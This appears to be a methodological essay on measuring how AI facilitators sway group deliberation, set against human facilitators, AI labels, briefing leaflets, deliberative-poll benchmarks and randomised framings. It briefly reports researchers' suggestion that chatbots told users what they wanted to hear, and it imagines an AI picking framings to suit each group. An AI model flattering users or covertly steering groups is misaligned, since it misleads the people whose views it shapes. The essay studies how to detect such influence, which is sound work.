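The Kampala figures give a rough idea of the spread between facilitators. If half of all meetings decide yes on a yes-or-no question, and facilitators explain 9% of the variation, the share of yes decisions differs between facilitators with a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points. If facilitators explain 35%, the standard deviation is about 30 points. Both standard deviations are smaller if most meetings reach the same decision. The 5.5-point change in a charity's share that Parisi and colleagues found with an AI facilitator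 might seem small next to these, though a budget share and a yes-or-no decision aren't directly comparable.

The yardstick can mislead, however, because it describes single groups. Suppose human facilitators shift the youth centre's share, relative to what each group would have decided alone, by random amounts with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 6 points. Suppose also that one AI shifts every group by 3 points towards the youth centre.

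In a single group, the AI's influence looks milder. If the human shifts are normally distributed, about 62% of human facilitators would move the group by more than 3 points in either direction. A resident who cares only about her own meeting might reasonably prefer the AI.

Now suppose that 100 groups each divide £10,000, each with a different human facilitator. Some facilitators push towards the youth centre and others towards the park, so most of the influence cancels out. The standard deviation of the average shift is

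$$\frac{6}{\sqrt{100}} = 0.6 \text{ points}$$

The AI's average shift is still 3 points, five times the typical human error in the average. Across the city, the AI moves £30,000 from parks to youth centres, while the human errors typically add up to about £6,000 in either direction. People who care about the city's parks as a whole therefore have good reason to prefer the officers. With only four groups, the AI's shift equals the typical human error in the average ($6/\sqrt{4} = 3$), and with more groups it is larger.

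How much the facilitators' influences cancel out depends on the number of facilitators as well as the number of groups. If ten officers ran ten groups each, and each officer pushed in a consistent direction, the typical error would be $6/\sqrt{10}$, or about 1.9 points. If one officer ran all 100 groups, it would be 6 points. An AI facilitator is much like that one officer, since the same model with the same instructions runs every meeting. It also resembles the 12 Yale facilitators who shared a script. Their influence couldn't average out because they were all reading the same arguments.

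Human facilitators can also share a bias without a script. Suppose the council's officers tend to like the youth centre, and shift their groups towards it by 4 points on average. Individual officers still vary around that figure with a standard deviation of 6. Over 100 groups with different officers, the average shift is now about 4 points, give or take 0.6, and adding more groups only makes it more certain to be close to 4. If $\mu$ is the average human shift and $a$ is the AI's shift, the AI's effect relative to human facilitators is

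$$D_{\text{human}} = a - \mu = 3 - 4 = -1$$

Compared with the officers, the AI appears to favour the park by a point, although it moves every group towards the youth centre. If the officers' average shift were 3 points, the comparison would show no effect. A comparison with human facilitators can't detect a bias that the humans and the AI share. Such a bias is plausible, since the officials in Kampala appeared to lean towards higher fees. Researchers can look for a shared bias by adding an arm without a facilitator, or by drawing facilitators from institutions with different interests. They can also ask facilitators for their preferences before the meetings, as Bosancianu and colleagues did.

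Some of the spread in facilitators' averages is due to chance, because groups differ even when they have the same facilitator. If groups with the same facilitator vary with a standard deviation of 12 points and each facilitator runs eight groups, the facilitators' averages will vary by about 4 points ($12/\sqrt{8}$) even if the facilitators have no influence. Researchers have to subtract this chance variation before they use the spread as a yardstick.

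The other problem is that the AI looks better when it is compared with worse facilitators. If the council replaced its officers with careless ones and the standard deviation rose from 6 to 12, the AI's 3 points would fall from half a standard deviation to a quarter, even though the AI hadn't changed.

### The effect of the label

The arms also differ in who participants believe is facilitating. People may respond differently to the same message if they think an AI wrote it.

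For *Artificial Intelligence in deliberation*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) surveyed 1,850 people in Germany in February 2025, using quotas to make the sample representative. Each respondent read descriptions of six tasks in an online deliberation, such as summarising contributions or flagging disruptive behaviour. The researchers randomly attributed three of the tasks to AI and three to humans. After each description, respondents said how interested they would be in taking part and what quality of discussion they expected.

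The share willing to take part was 47.4% when humans did the task and 40.0% when AI did. The share who expected good quality fell from 56.9% to 47.5%. On the seven-point scales, both differences were about 0.3 points. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch call this drop the AI penalty. It was larger among people who worried about the risks of AI, and smaller among those who saw benefits in AI or tended to think of it as human-like. Among people who showed no interest in at least one AI-run format, 45% gave distrust or fear of AI as a reason.

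None of the respondents took part in a deliberation or saw an AI facilitate one, so the penalty reflects their expectations. People who have used such systems may feel differently. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch contrast their result with research on the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator that, according to *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), outperformed human mediators. Attitudes may also have changed since early 2025 as more people use AI.

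Seeing the facilitator's messages doesn't necessarily remove the penalty. In a survey experiment in *AI-Powered Discussion Facilitation*, participants read heated online conversations, each followed by an identically worded facilitator's message labeled either "AI" or "Human". They rated the facilitator as less warm and less competent when the message was labeled "AI", although participants who had already been exposed to the AI facilitator were much less averse to it.

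People can dislike a facilitator without deciding differently because of it. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) tested the same bot in real discussions under the names "Moderator" and "AI Moderator". Participants made about the same number of different arguments under either name (a difference of 0.08, p = 0.57). They also rated the discussion 0.19 points less representative with the bot, under both names.

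Labels seem to make little difference to persuasion either. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), some participants were told that a message about a policy came from an expert AI model, and others that it came from a human policy expert. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing* that the messages changed people's views by almost 10 points and that the label had no effect on this change, even though most participants believed the label. Each participant read one message alone, whereas a facilitator speaks to a group several times and relies on its cooperation, so a label could matter more in facilitation.

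A study can separate the effect of the label from the effect of the facilitator by varying them independently. *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026) did this with relationship advice written by people or by an AI, which was labelled correctly, incorrectly or not at all. Participants rated the AI's advice higher in overall quality even when it was labelled as human, or when human advice was labelled as AI, so the preference in that study came from the text.

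With the residents, the same design would have four arms. The figures are invented, and the two truthful arms match the earlier example.

| Who runs the discussion | Residents believe it is a person | Residents believe it is an AI |
|---|---|---|
| A person | 47% | 44% |
| An AI | 48% | 45% |

The comparison with truthful labels gives the familiar −2 points (45 − 47). The undisclosed AI arm, at 48%, splits this into two parts:

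$$45 - 47 = (45 - 48) + (48 - 47) = -3 + 1$$

The AI label lowers the youth centre's share by 3 points, and the AI's conduct raises it by 1. A researcher with only the truthful arms would see a net fall of 2 points and conclude that the AI steers groups slightly towards the park, when its questions and summaries steer them towards the youth centre. The arm in which a person runs the discussion under an AI label checks whether the label has the same effect when a person facilitates as when the AI does. The effect is the same here (44 − 47 = −3). If it differed, the researcher would have to report a separate label effect for each facilitator.

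Telling residents that an AI is a person is deception, and some ethics committees won't allow it. A neutral name like "Moderator" avoids an outright lie. Participants will still guess, so researchers should ask them at the end whether they thought a person or an AI was running the discussion. The human facilitator also has to type in the same chat, because a voice or a face would reveal that they are human. Speed might also reveal the AI if it posts a polished summary two seconds after the last message.

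The relevant effect depends on the decision. Someone checking whether the AI runs discussions impartially needs the 1-point effect of its conduct. A council that will tell residents about the AI needs the effect of −2 points, since residents will see the label at every meeting.

The council also has to consider who turns up. In the German survey, the AI description put off about one in six people who would otherwise have been willing to take part. If those people tend to prefer the park, an invitation that mentions the AI will raise the youth centre's share before the discussion starts. Researchers can exclude this effect from the comparison by sending everyone the same invitation, revealing the facilitator only after random assignment and counting how many people then leave. To include it, they can randomise the invitation and compare the decisions of those who come.

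## Comparing with standard briefing materials

The council sends residents a leaflet before they meet. If a resident complains that the AI raised points missing from the leaflet, the obvious comparison is with people who had only the leaflet. Using them as the baseline assumes that the leaflet is fair, so any slant in it carries over into the baseline.

### How organisers write and vet the materials

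Deliberative polls, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s, have some of the most carefully prepared briefing materials. The organisers survey a random sample of the public and then give the participants the materials. The participants discuss the issue in small groups, question experts who disagree with each other, and answer the survey again. They answer in private and don't have to agree, so the outcome is an average opinion rather than a group decision.

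America in One Room, a 2019 national poll in the United States, gave participants a booklet with arguments for and against each proposal. Policy experts from both parties and an advisory committee prepared and vetted the booklet, according to Participedia, an online database of public participation projects.

In Tanzania, the organisers of a poll on natural gas used a thirty-minute video instead. Sandefur, Birdsall and colleagues (2020) explain in *Deliberative Democracy and the Resource Curse* that they first met with experts and political leaders to agree on the policy questions. Researchers, industry representatives, civil society leaders, government agencies and politicians from all three major parties then contributed to the script and approved it.

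This kind of vetting catches whatever one side would object to, but misses any assumption that all the reviewers share. Supporters of the youth centre and supporters of the park might both approve a leaflet that never mentions spending the money on anything else. Stanford University reports that participants rate the materials and experts very highly, but people who learned about an issue from a booklet will also find it hard to notice what it left out.

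### Two meanings of "status quo" materials

"Status quo" materials can mean whatever the organisers would ordinarily send, or materials that treat current policy as the default and present every other option as a change.

If the youth centre got 40% last year, a leaflet that treats that split as the default would describe giving it 45% this year as a £500 cut to the park. The council's ordinary leaflet might do that, or it might describe the two projects without mentioning last year. The council needs to use its ordinary leaflet in the baseline, including any slant, if it wants to know what would change when it adds an AI to its usual process. That comparison doesn't show that the leaflet was neutral.

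### What each comparison isolates

The council could run four arms using a leaflet, a discussion and an AI. The figures are invented, and the last three match those in the earlier examples.

| Arm | Youth centre's share | Change from the row above | What the change isolates |
|---|---|---|---|
| No leaflet and no discussion | 38% | | |
| Leaflet alone | 35% | −3 points | The leaflet |
| Leaflet and discussion without a facilitator | 40% | +5 points | Discussion |
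| Leaflet and AI-facilitated discussion | 45% | +5 points | The AI facilitator |

The resident with the complaint needs the last two rows, where everyone has read the same leaflet and talked about it.

Even that comparison can mix two effects, because an AI that answers factual questions adds information as well as running the discussion. The council could separate them by adding an arm in which the AI is limited to facts from the leaflet. If the council plans to replace the leaflet with the AI, it also needs an arm with the AI and no leaflet, because the AI may have more influence on people who haven't read the leaflet.

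### Information and deliberation in Tanzania

The Tanzanian poll shows how different the effects of materials and deliberation can be. Sandefur and colleagues surveyed 2,001 adults in 200 villages and urban blocks. They randomly selected 702 to watch the video and invited 401 of them to a two-day event in Dar es Salaam in April 2015. The 370 who came alternated between discussions in groups of about 15 and question sessions with experts. Some weeks later, the researchers interviewed 93% of the original sample by phone.

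The table gives effects in standard deviations, relative to people in places where nobody saw the video.

| Outcome | Video alone | Video and deliberation |
|---|---|---|
| Support for exporting gas over subsidising energy at home | −0.02 | +0.27 |
| Support for saving the revenue over spending it | +0.01 | −0.04 |
| Support for paying the revenue to households as cash | −0.01 | −0.29 |
| Support for spending on social services over infrastructure | +0.03 | +0.13 |
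| Support for transparency and oversight | +0.02 | +0.14 |
| Knowledge about the gas | +0.13 | +0.33 |

(Sandefur and colleagues give about 0.3 for social services in their text, but their table of results has 0.13.)

The video taught people something about the gas without measurably changing their views on any policy. The margins of error are roughly ±0.1, so it could still have had a small effect on those views. Deliberation changed several views, most of all on cash payments.

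If an AI had facilitated these groups without influencing them, it would still have appeared to reduce support for cash payments by 0.28 standard deviations compared with the video alone.

Sandefur and colleagues credit the changes in opinion to deliberation rather than to information. But the event also gave participants more information, through two days of access to experts. The researchers call the knowledge gains in the two arms statistically indistinguishable, but the gap of 0.20 is about two and a half times its standard error, by a rough calculation that treats the two estimates as independent. Some of the change in opinion may have come from the experts' answers. An arm in which people watched the expert sessions but had no group discussions would have helped to separate the effect of those answers from the effect of discussion.

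Participants didn't just adopt the orthodox economic position. Economists generally favoured exporting the gas, but their standard advice was also to save much of the revenue, and support for saving didn't change.

### A poll with an automated facilitator

*Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* (Fishkin et al., 2025) reports on a 2021 poll in which 962 Americans discussed climate and energy policy by video in 104 small groups. An automated facilitator, which the paper calls a moderator, gave each speaker 45 seconds at a time, nudged people who weren't participating and intervened when someone was uncivil. It also took the groups through a list of proposals with arguments for and against each. The groups made some decisions themselves, such as whether they had discussed a proposal enough.

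Participants' views changed significantly on 66 of 72 questions, almost always towards doing more about climate change. On many issues, Republican support for action rose from around 35% to 55% or more. On 22 of the 27 most polarised questions, the change was significant relative to a control group of 661 people.

The control group only answered the questionnaires. The deliberators had briefing materials, group discussions, expert panels and the automated facilitator, so the comparison measures the effect of all four together. It supports the conclusion that a poll run this way can change opinions much as a face-to-face poll does. But the facilitator might have caused a lot of the change or none of it. To isolate its effect, the researchers would have needed another group with the same materials and experts, and either a human facilitator or none.

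Participants rated the platform at least as highly as participants in other projects had rated human moderators. The two sets of ratings come from different people discussing different topics, and they measure satisfaction, which is weak evidence of whether the software changed anyone's views.

### DeliberationBench

A separate project, *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), uses this poll and three others as a standard for judging AI. It argues that an AI's influence on people's views should resemble that of a deliberative poll on the same topic.

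Hewitt and colleagues give three reasons for trusting such polls. First, people who disagree about tax can still agree that a poll is a fair process, so nobody has to decide in advance which way opinions ought to move. Second, participants learn about the issue and hear opposing views, so their changes of opinion are better informed. Third, participants change their minds mainly because of reasons they accept, which respects their autonomy. Hewitt and colleagues argue that if AI conversations move people in similar ways, this is initial evidence that the AI's influence is acceptable too.

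The benchmark has 65 proposals on 12 topics.

| Deliberative poll | US participants | Topics in the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| America in One Room (2019) | 523 | Tax reform; benefit reform |
| America in One Room: Climate and Energy (2021) | 962 | Fossil fuel targets; alternative energy |
| America in One Room: Democratic Reform (2022) | 582 | Ranked-choice voting; how easy voting should be |
| Meta Community Forum (2023) | 393 | Six topics on how AI chatbots should behave |

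The researchers recruited 4,088 Americans through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. Each person rated the proposals on one topic from 0 to 10, chatted with an AI and rated them again. Three quarters discussed the topic, and the rest discussed travel. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of six models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. For those who discussed the topic, the model's only special instruction was not to reveal its name or maker. These conversations lasted about ten minutes on average.

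Proposals with a higher average change in support during the original poll also tended to have a higher average change after the AI conversations, both for the proposals on US politics (p = 0.02) and for those on chatbots (p = 0.01). Among people who had discussed travel, there was no significant association (p = 0.46 and p = 0.26).

Hewitt and colleagues conclude that discussing the topic caused the similarity. That is plausible, but a significant result in one arm and a non-significant result in another don't show that the arms differ. The travel arm was a third of the size, so its averages were noisier, which weakens a correlation. A direct test of the difference between the two associations would be more convincing.

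Correlation is also unaffected by any shift that is the same for every proposal. Suppose a poll changes support for three proposals by +1, 0 and −1 points, and an AI changes it by +3, +2 and +1. The correlation is perfect, but the AI raised support for the third proposal when the poll lowered it, so the benchmark should also report how often the two moved opinion in opposite directions.

The models had similar effects. Only one of the 12 topics showed a significant difference between them, and it wasn't significant after correcting for multiple tests. Participants rated conversations with DeepSeek's model well and those with GPT-5 lower than the others on most qualities, so more pleasant conversations apparently didn't have more influence.

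The AI conversations and the polls affected polarisation differently. The gap between Democrats' and Republicans' average views shrank by 0.31 points in the original polls but barely changed after the AI conversations (+0.03, p = 0.71). The standard deviation of opinions fell by 0.13 in the polls and rose by about 0.1 with the AI, although that rise wasn't significantly different from the change in the travel arm (p = 0.07). Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have told users what they wanted to hear. In a group, other participants can disagree with them.

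Part of the contrast may come from how researchers measured the polls. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) analysed two large online polls, including the 2023 Meta forum, and found that opinions consistently converged among people who only answered the surveys. Among deliberators, opinions converged on some issues and diverged on others. So when opinions are closer together after deliberation than before, deliberation isn't necessarily the cause.

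All the AI conversations were one-to-one, so the results don't show what an AI facilitator would do. But researchers could use the same method to test a facilitator by having it run groups on the same 65 proposals.

### Whether agreement with a poll clears the AI

Like the comparison with human facilitators, this benchmark can't detect a bias that the AI shares with its standard. A poll's materials, experts and facilitators could all be biased. Suppose the council's leaflet gives the youth centre's running costs but not the park's, which pushes readers towards the park. A chatbot that learned about the projects from the same council documents may leave out the same costs and push people the same way. The benchmark would count this as agreement. A chatbot that found the missing costs would disagree with the poll, although it had informed people better.

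Something like this could have happened here. The polls took place between 2019 and 2023, so the models may have trained on the booklets or the experts' sources. An automated facilitator also ran the discussions in the climate poll, so one AI system helped set the standard for others.

Hewitt and colleagues accept much of this. They write that no process can be completely free of bias, and that experts can't choose what goes into briefing materials from a "view from nowhere". They claim that, other things being equal, influence is better when it is in line with a careful process. They also accept that an AI might sometimes do better than a poll, and recommend investigating large differences one by one.

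Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt state their assumptions more explicitly in *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, an article for the Cosmos Institute. They assume that opinion changes in a poll come mainly from good influences, such as new information and reflection, and that another random sample would change its mind in roughly the same way. They don't want developers to train models to match the polls. A near-zero or negative correlation is a reason to worry, but a perfect correlation isn't the goal, and a model could move people in the right direction with bad arguments. They recommend using the benchmark alongside tests of accuracy and of whether a model represents different viewpoints fairly.

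This is a good defence of the benchmark as an alarm. It doesn't support the stronger statement in the paper's abstract that the models have "broadly epistemically desirable effects", because a shared bias would produce the same correlation.

In Tanzania, the video alone changed no policy views, so a slanted video could have steered participants only through the discussions, for instance by affecting which arguments came up. In another poll, with 617 participants, *Beyond Polarization* found that support expressed in a group's discussion strongly predicted the group's later opinions, though groups that already liked a proposal would also say more in its favour. Facilitators can steer groups too, as in São Tomé, but Sandefur and colleagues found no sign that their facilitators had moved participants towards the facilitators' own views. The most direct check on the materials would be to give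 different groups different vetted versions and see whether the results change.

### Treating current policy as neutral

Materials that use current policy as the default raise a further problem, familiar to legal scholars from a debate about the US Supreme Court. In the early twentieth century, the Court struck down several laws that protected workers, including a limit on bakers' hours in *Lochner v. New York* (1905). Cass Sunstein's *Lochner's Legacy* (1987) argued that the Court's main mistake was its choice of baseline. According to the summary in Bernstein's *Lochner's Legacy's Legacy* (2003), the justices saw the market order under the common law as part of nature, when it was itself a product of law, and judged new laws as departures from it.

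Bernstein disputes this account of the Court, but the point about baselines doesn't depend on the history. Last year's 40% for the youth centre was also somebody's decision. A 45% share takes £500 from the park compared with last year's split, but £500 from the youth centre compared with an equal split. A leaflet that mentions only one of these losses favours one side, even if every figure in it is correct.

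Evidence suggests that people favour whatever they already have. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) describes a survey of electricity customers in California, some of whom had much more reliable service than others. The customers chose between six combinations of reliability and price. Of those with reliable service, 60.2% preferred to keep it, and only 5.7% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other customers had. Of those with unreliable service, 58.3% preferred to keep it, and only 5.8% chose the reliable service.

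Bostrom and Ord call this kind of preference status quo bias when people inappropriately favour an option because it is the current one. Their reversal test is a way to look for this bias. Someone who thinks that changing a quantity in either direction would be bad should explain why the current value happens to be about the best one. Most possible values aren't, so it would be a coincidence if the current one were.

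The corporate tax question in the 2019 poll makes a good test case. According to the list of proposals in *DeliberationBench*, it asked participants how far they supported lowering the US rate from 21% to 15%. The reversed question would ask how far they support raising it by the same six points, to 27%. Suppose 60% of participants oppose the cut and 55% oppose the increase. The two figures add up to 115%, so at least 15% must oppose both.

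Those people may have good reasons. Bostrom and Ord accept that the cost of a transition can justify staying put, and companies may have invested on the assumption that the rate would be 21%. Risk can also justify it, if the likely harm from a change outweighs the likely benefit. But being the current rate isn't by itself a reason to keep 21%. Congress set it only in 2017, lowering it from 35%. Anyone who regards the current rate as neutral has to accept that a single vote moved the neutral rate by 14 points.

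Six points is also a large step. Someone whose ideal rate is 23%, and who likes other rates less the further they are from it, would prefer 21% to both 15% and 27% without being biased. Bostrom and Ord note that the test is less decisive for large changes, since a wide range is more likely to contain the best value. Asking about 20% and 22% would be a stricter test. The test can't be applied to some of the other proposals, such as making election day a national holiday, because they have no quantity to move the other way.

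The tax question also limits what the poll can measure. People who want to keep the tax rate at 21% and people who want to raise it to 27% both oppose the cut. If an AI persuaded a group to move from 21% to 27%, the group's answers might hardly change, and a comparison with the poll would miss most of the AI's influence.

Researchers can use the reversed question to check an AI facilitator directly. They would have it lead some groups discussing a cut to 15% and others discussing a rise to 27%, and count how often it asks each side to justify its view. If it asks supporters of the change more often than opponents in both sets of groups, it is treating 21% as the default.

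## Comparing with a random draw of framings

A facilitator has to choose some wording for the question, and can describe a 45% share for the youth centre as a cut to the park or as a step towards an equal split. The council can list the wordings it would accept and draw one at random for each group, so it doesn't have to decide which is neutral. The average result across the draws is then the baseline. This baseline suits the complaint from the resident who said the AI always named the youth centre first.

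### How the draw works

Suppose the council asks whether the youth centre should get 45% of the £10,000. Residents discuss this in groups of five and then vote yes or no. Every group has the same leaflet, which includes last year's figures. The council accepts four ways of putting the question. The results are invented.

| Framing | How the facilitator puts the question | Residents voting yes |
|---|---|---|
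| Loss | Should the park lose £500 so that the youth centre gets £4,500? | 40% |
| Rise | Should the youth centre's share rise from 40% to 45%? | 44% |
| Plain | Should the youth centre get 45% and the park 55%? | 52% |
| Equality | Should the council move closer to an equal split by giving the youth centre £500 more? | 64% |

The council gives each framing a weight, here a quarter, and assigns framings to groups at random with those probabilities. For any one group, the baseline outcome is

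$$R = \sum_f w_f\,Y(f)$$

where $Y(f)$ is the percentage of the group that would vote yes with framing $f$, and $w_f$ is the weight of that framing. The weights add up to 1. Each group discusses the question under only one framing, but random assignment lets researchers estimate the average of $R$ over groups, which is (40 + 44 + 52 + 64)/4 = 50%. If the AI always chooses the plain framing when it can word the question itself, 52% vote yes and its effect relative to this baseline is +2 points.

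The same AI should run the discussions in the baseline groups, with instructions that fix the framing of its opening question and its summaries. If a person ran those discussions, the comparison would mix the effect of the choice of framing with the effects of every other difference between the AI and that person.

Researchers should also compare the AI with the whole distribution. An effect of 2 points is small when acceptable framings produce anywhere from 40% to 64% support for the youth centre. An AI whose groups voted 64% in favour would raise support as much as the most favourable listed framing. If its groups voted 70% in favour, it must have done something that none of the listed framings does, such as adding its own arguments.

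The average can also hide how the AI chooses framings. An AI that used the loss framing with 58% of groups and the equality framing with 42% would have an average of 50% and an effect of zero, even though it used only the two most extreme framings. It might even be choosing framings to suit each group, such as the equality framing for young parents and the loss framing for dog owners. To detect this, researchers need to log which framing the AI used with each group.

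An effect as small as 2 points is also hard to detect. With 100 groups for each framing and 400 in which the AI chooses the framing, the standard error of the effect would be about 2 points, assuming a correlation of 0.2 between votes within a group.

### What counts as a framing

Salant and Rubinstein's *(A, f)* (2008) defines a frame in a way that helps in drawing up the list. In standard economic theory, a person's choice depends only on the set of options, $A$. The paper adds a frame, $f$, which is anything people can observe that doesn't affect which option is better but still affects what they choose. Its first example is the order of candidates on a ballot.

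They warn that information that bears on the options isn't a frame. If the youth centre would have to close with less than 45%, residents who learn this have a good reason to vote differently. A question that mentions the closure doesn't belong on a list with questions that don't, because the draw would treat a real reason as an accident of wording. Giving every group the same leaflet first reduces this problem, because the question then only changes what residents have in mind.

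Some cases are still difficult. Residents might think taking money from the park is worse than failing to give it the same amount, so the loss framing could remind them of something they care about. *(A, f)* also assumes that a frame affects choice only through psychology or procedure, whereas *Decisions with Endogenous Frames* argues that frames also matter for people's welfare. A random draw doesn't determine which framings are acceptable, so somebody has to decide that.

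Repetition can also be a frame. In one of Salant and Rubinstein's examples, a person multiplies the appeal of each option by the number of advertisements for it and chooses the option with the highest score. Suppose a 50/30/20 split has an appeal of 3 and a 50/50/0 split has an appeal of 2. With one mention each, the person chooses 50/30/20. If a facilitator's summary mentions 50/50/0 a second time, that split scores 4 and wins. Parisi and colleagues gave a similar explanation for the charity result. Anyone who ignores the number of mentions learns nothing from the choices, since enough repetition can make any option win. Experimenters therefore have to fix or record how often the facilitator repeats a proposal.

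Sometimes a group's decision doesn't depend on the framing. *Beyond revealed preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2009) proposes, roughly, that one option counts as unambiguously chosen over another if a person never picks the other when the first is available. The rule is about one person's choices, but a council could apply it to votes. In the example, yes wins with the plain and equality framings and loses with the other two, so neither answer is unambiguously chosen. If all four framings had produced a yes vote of between 52% and 64%, yes would have won every time, and the AI's choice of framing could have changed only the margin.

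### Near-copies and the choice of weights

The average depends on what is on the list. Suppose a supporter of the youth centre suggests two more questions: "Should the council narrow the gap between the projects by giving the youth centre £500 more?" and "Should the council make the split more even by giving the youth centre £500 more?" Both are near-copies of the equality framing, and both get 64%. With equal weights for all six, the average is

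$$\frac{40 + 44 + 52 + 64 + 64 + 64}{6} \approx 54.7$$

The AI's groups still vote 52% in favour, but its measured effect has gone from +2 to −2.7 points. It appeared to favour the youth centre and now appears to favour the park, although neither the AI nor the residents have changed. With 20 versions of the equality framing, the average would be 61.6%.

An obvious remedy is to group near-copies and make them share one weight. Berriaud, Wangsutthitham and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus*, study this problem on social media, where a campaign can post thousands of variations of one claim. Their simplest rule gives every class of equivalent items the same total weight and divides it equally within the class:

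$$w_f = \frac{1}{\text{number of classes} \times \text{size of the class containing } f}$$

The three equality framings get 1/12 each, the others get 1/4 each, and the average returns to 50%.

But people can disagree about which framings are near-copies, and even with no copies added, the grouping can change which side the AI seems to favour. The loss and rise framings both describe a change from last year. If they share one weight and the other two framings each get their own, the average is (42 + 52 + 64)/3, or 52.7%, and the AI is 0.7 points below it. Someone else might group the plain and equality framings instead, because neither mentions a loss or last year's share. The average is then 47.3%, and the AI is 4.7 points above it.

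Berriaud and colleagues average the weights over a range of similarity cutoffs instead of relying on one. Adding near-copies, however many, then brings only a limited gain, mostly at the expense of existing items that resemble them. But the method needs a numerical measure of how far apart two items are. They leave that choice open and say it should be transparent and agreed. With this method, the council would be assuming that the measure of similarity is neutral, instead of assuming that the list is.

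No rule for sharing weight is perfect either. It seems reasonable that a cluster of near-copies should together have about the weight of one item, and that two nearly identical items should have nearly equal weights. *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (Berriaud and Wattenhofer, 2025) shows that these requirements can conflict if the rule also treats symmetrical items alike. The conflict arises when clusters contain smaller clusters. Suppose three framings are very similar, and two of them are almost the same. If those two share one weight, each gets half as much as the third, even though the third is nearly identical to them too.

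The council could also let the opposing sides nominate framings and give each side half the total weight, however many it nominates, so that neither side gains by adding near-copies. Each side could object to nominations it considers inaccurate, as the parties do when they vet briefing materials. If supporters nominated only the equality framing and opponents only the loss framing, the average would be 52%, the same as the AI's figure.

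This seems the fairest way to settle a dispute between two organised sides, but it has drawbacks. The side with the better copywriter shifts the average in its favour, and wordings that neither side likes, such as the plain one, get no weight. Residents who want to spend the money on something else have nobody to nominate wordings for them. Whichever method the council uses, it should fix the list and the weights before it sees any results. Otherwise, it could pick the grouping that makes the AI look neutral.

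### When the AI writes the list

It would be quick to ask the AI itself for 20 acceptable framings and draw from those. If the AI tends to favour the youth centre, though, all 20 may do so too. Let $s$ be a shift that is present both when the AI chooses freely and under every framing on the list. Because the weights add up to 1, the shift cancels:

$$\big(Y(\text{AI}) + s\big) - \sum_f w_f\big(Y(f) + s\big) = Y(\text{AI}) - \sum_f w_f\,Y(f)$$

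The charity experiment suggests how much of a facilitator's effect could disappear in this comparison. If we treat the two facilitator styles that Parisi and colleagues tested as equally weighted framings, their effects on the Global Fund for Women's share average −4.65 points, and each style differs from that average by only 0.85 points.

| Facilitator | Effect relative to groups without AI | Effect relative to the average of the two styles |
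|---|---|---|
| Watching for problems | −5.5 points | −0.85 points |
| Summarising | −3.8 points | +0.85 points |

Relative to the two facilitators' average, one slightly reduces the charity's share and the other slightly increases it, so the comparison doesn't show the loss they have in common.

The two styles aren't really framings, and some of the loss they share may be chance. But both ran on the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, with prompts that called it a neutral facilitator and told it to help the group towards consensus. If that model tends to repeat unusual proposals, it could do so in either style.

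People with different views should therefore write the framings. Using models from several companies may not be enough, since Hewitt and colleagues found that six companies' models had similar effects on opinions. Even when people write the list, the same AI still runs the baseline groups, so any influence it has under every framing cancels out. A random draw tests only the AI's choice of framing. Detecting the rest of its influence requires another arm without AI, which is where the 4.65 points appear in the charity experiment.

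### Neutrality before and after the draw

Before the draw, no framing on the list has an advantage beyond its weight. After it, each group has one particular framing, and none of the four produces exactly 50%. The standard deviation of the results around the average is

$$\sqrt{\frac{(-10)^2 + (-6)^2 + 2^2 + 14^2}{4}} \approx 9.2 \text{ points}$$

so a single draw typically misses the average by about 9 points.

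If the council holds one large meeting and the vote matches these percentages, the draw decides the result, because the plain and equality framings produce a majority and the loss and rise framings don't. A park supporter who loses under the equality framing can correctly say that the loss framing would have reversed the vote. The draw gave her a fair chance, but that isn't much comfort if she thinks the decision should depend on what residents want.

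Elections raise the same problem. In California's city council and school board elections, the order of names on the ballot is close to random. Meredith and Salant (2012), in *On the Causes and Consequences of Ballot Order Effects*, found that candidates listed first won office 4 to 5 percentage points more often than they would have without an order effect, with a larger advantage in races with more candidates. This implies that roughly one race in 20 to 25 went to the first-listed candidate because of the listing. Kellogg Insight, a business school's magazine, quotes Salant as saying one in ten, which is hard to reconcile with 4 to 5 points unless he meant one in ten of the races that first-listed candidates won. On either figure, a random order gives candidates an equal chance of being listed first, but the order drawn still decides some races.

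With many groups, the council can also achieve neutrality after the draw. If 100 groups each draw a framing separately, chance shifts the overall average by about 0.9 points ($9.2/\sqrt{100}$). Assigning exactly 25 groups to each framing removes that shift. This isn't possible with a single meeting. The facilitator could ask the same residents all four questions, but the order may then affect their answers.

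The AI always uses the plain framing, which keeps it closer to the average than a draw of the loss, rise or equality framing would. That makes the AI a better choice than the lottery for a single meeting. Over 100 meetings, the lottery does better because its deviations from the average mostly cancel out, as the officers' did.

### The average isn't what people want

The average over framings is not the group's true opinion with the effects of wording removed. Goldin and Reck (2018) explain why in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*. In their example, an internet company asks customers for permission to use their data, and 40% give permission if they have to opt in, compared with 65% if they have to opt out.

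If the default only ever pushes people towards itself, the 40% who give permission even when they have to opt in presumably want to, the 35% who refuse even when they have to opt out presumably don't, and the remaining 25% go along with the default. Among the 75% who choose consistently, 40/75, or about 53%, are in favour. For the whole population, Goldin and Reck can say only that the share in favour is between 40% and 65%, because the choices of the other 25% don't reveal what they want.

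Drawing the default at random gives an average of 52.5%. This is slightly closer to 50% than the figure for consistent customers, because the average includes the people who follow the default, half as a yes and half as a no. Goldin and Reck point out that the same bias could change the result of a referendum that needs more than a simple majority. Suppose 50% of voters say yes under either of two wordings, 20% say no under either, and 30% follow the wording. The average is 65%, which falls short of a two-thirds threshold, even though 71% of the voters whose answer doesn't depend on the wording are in favour.

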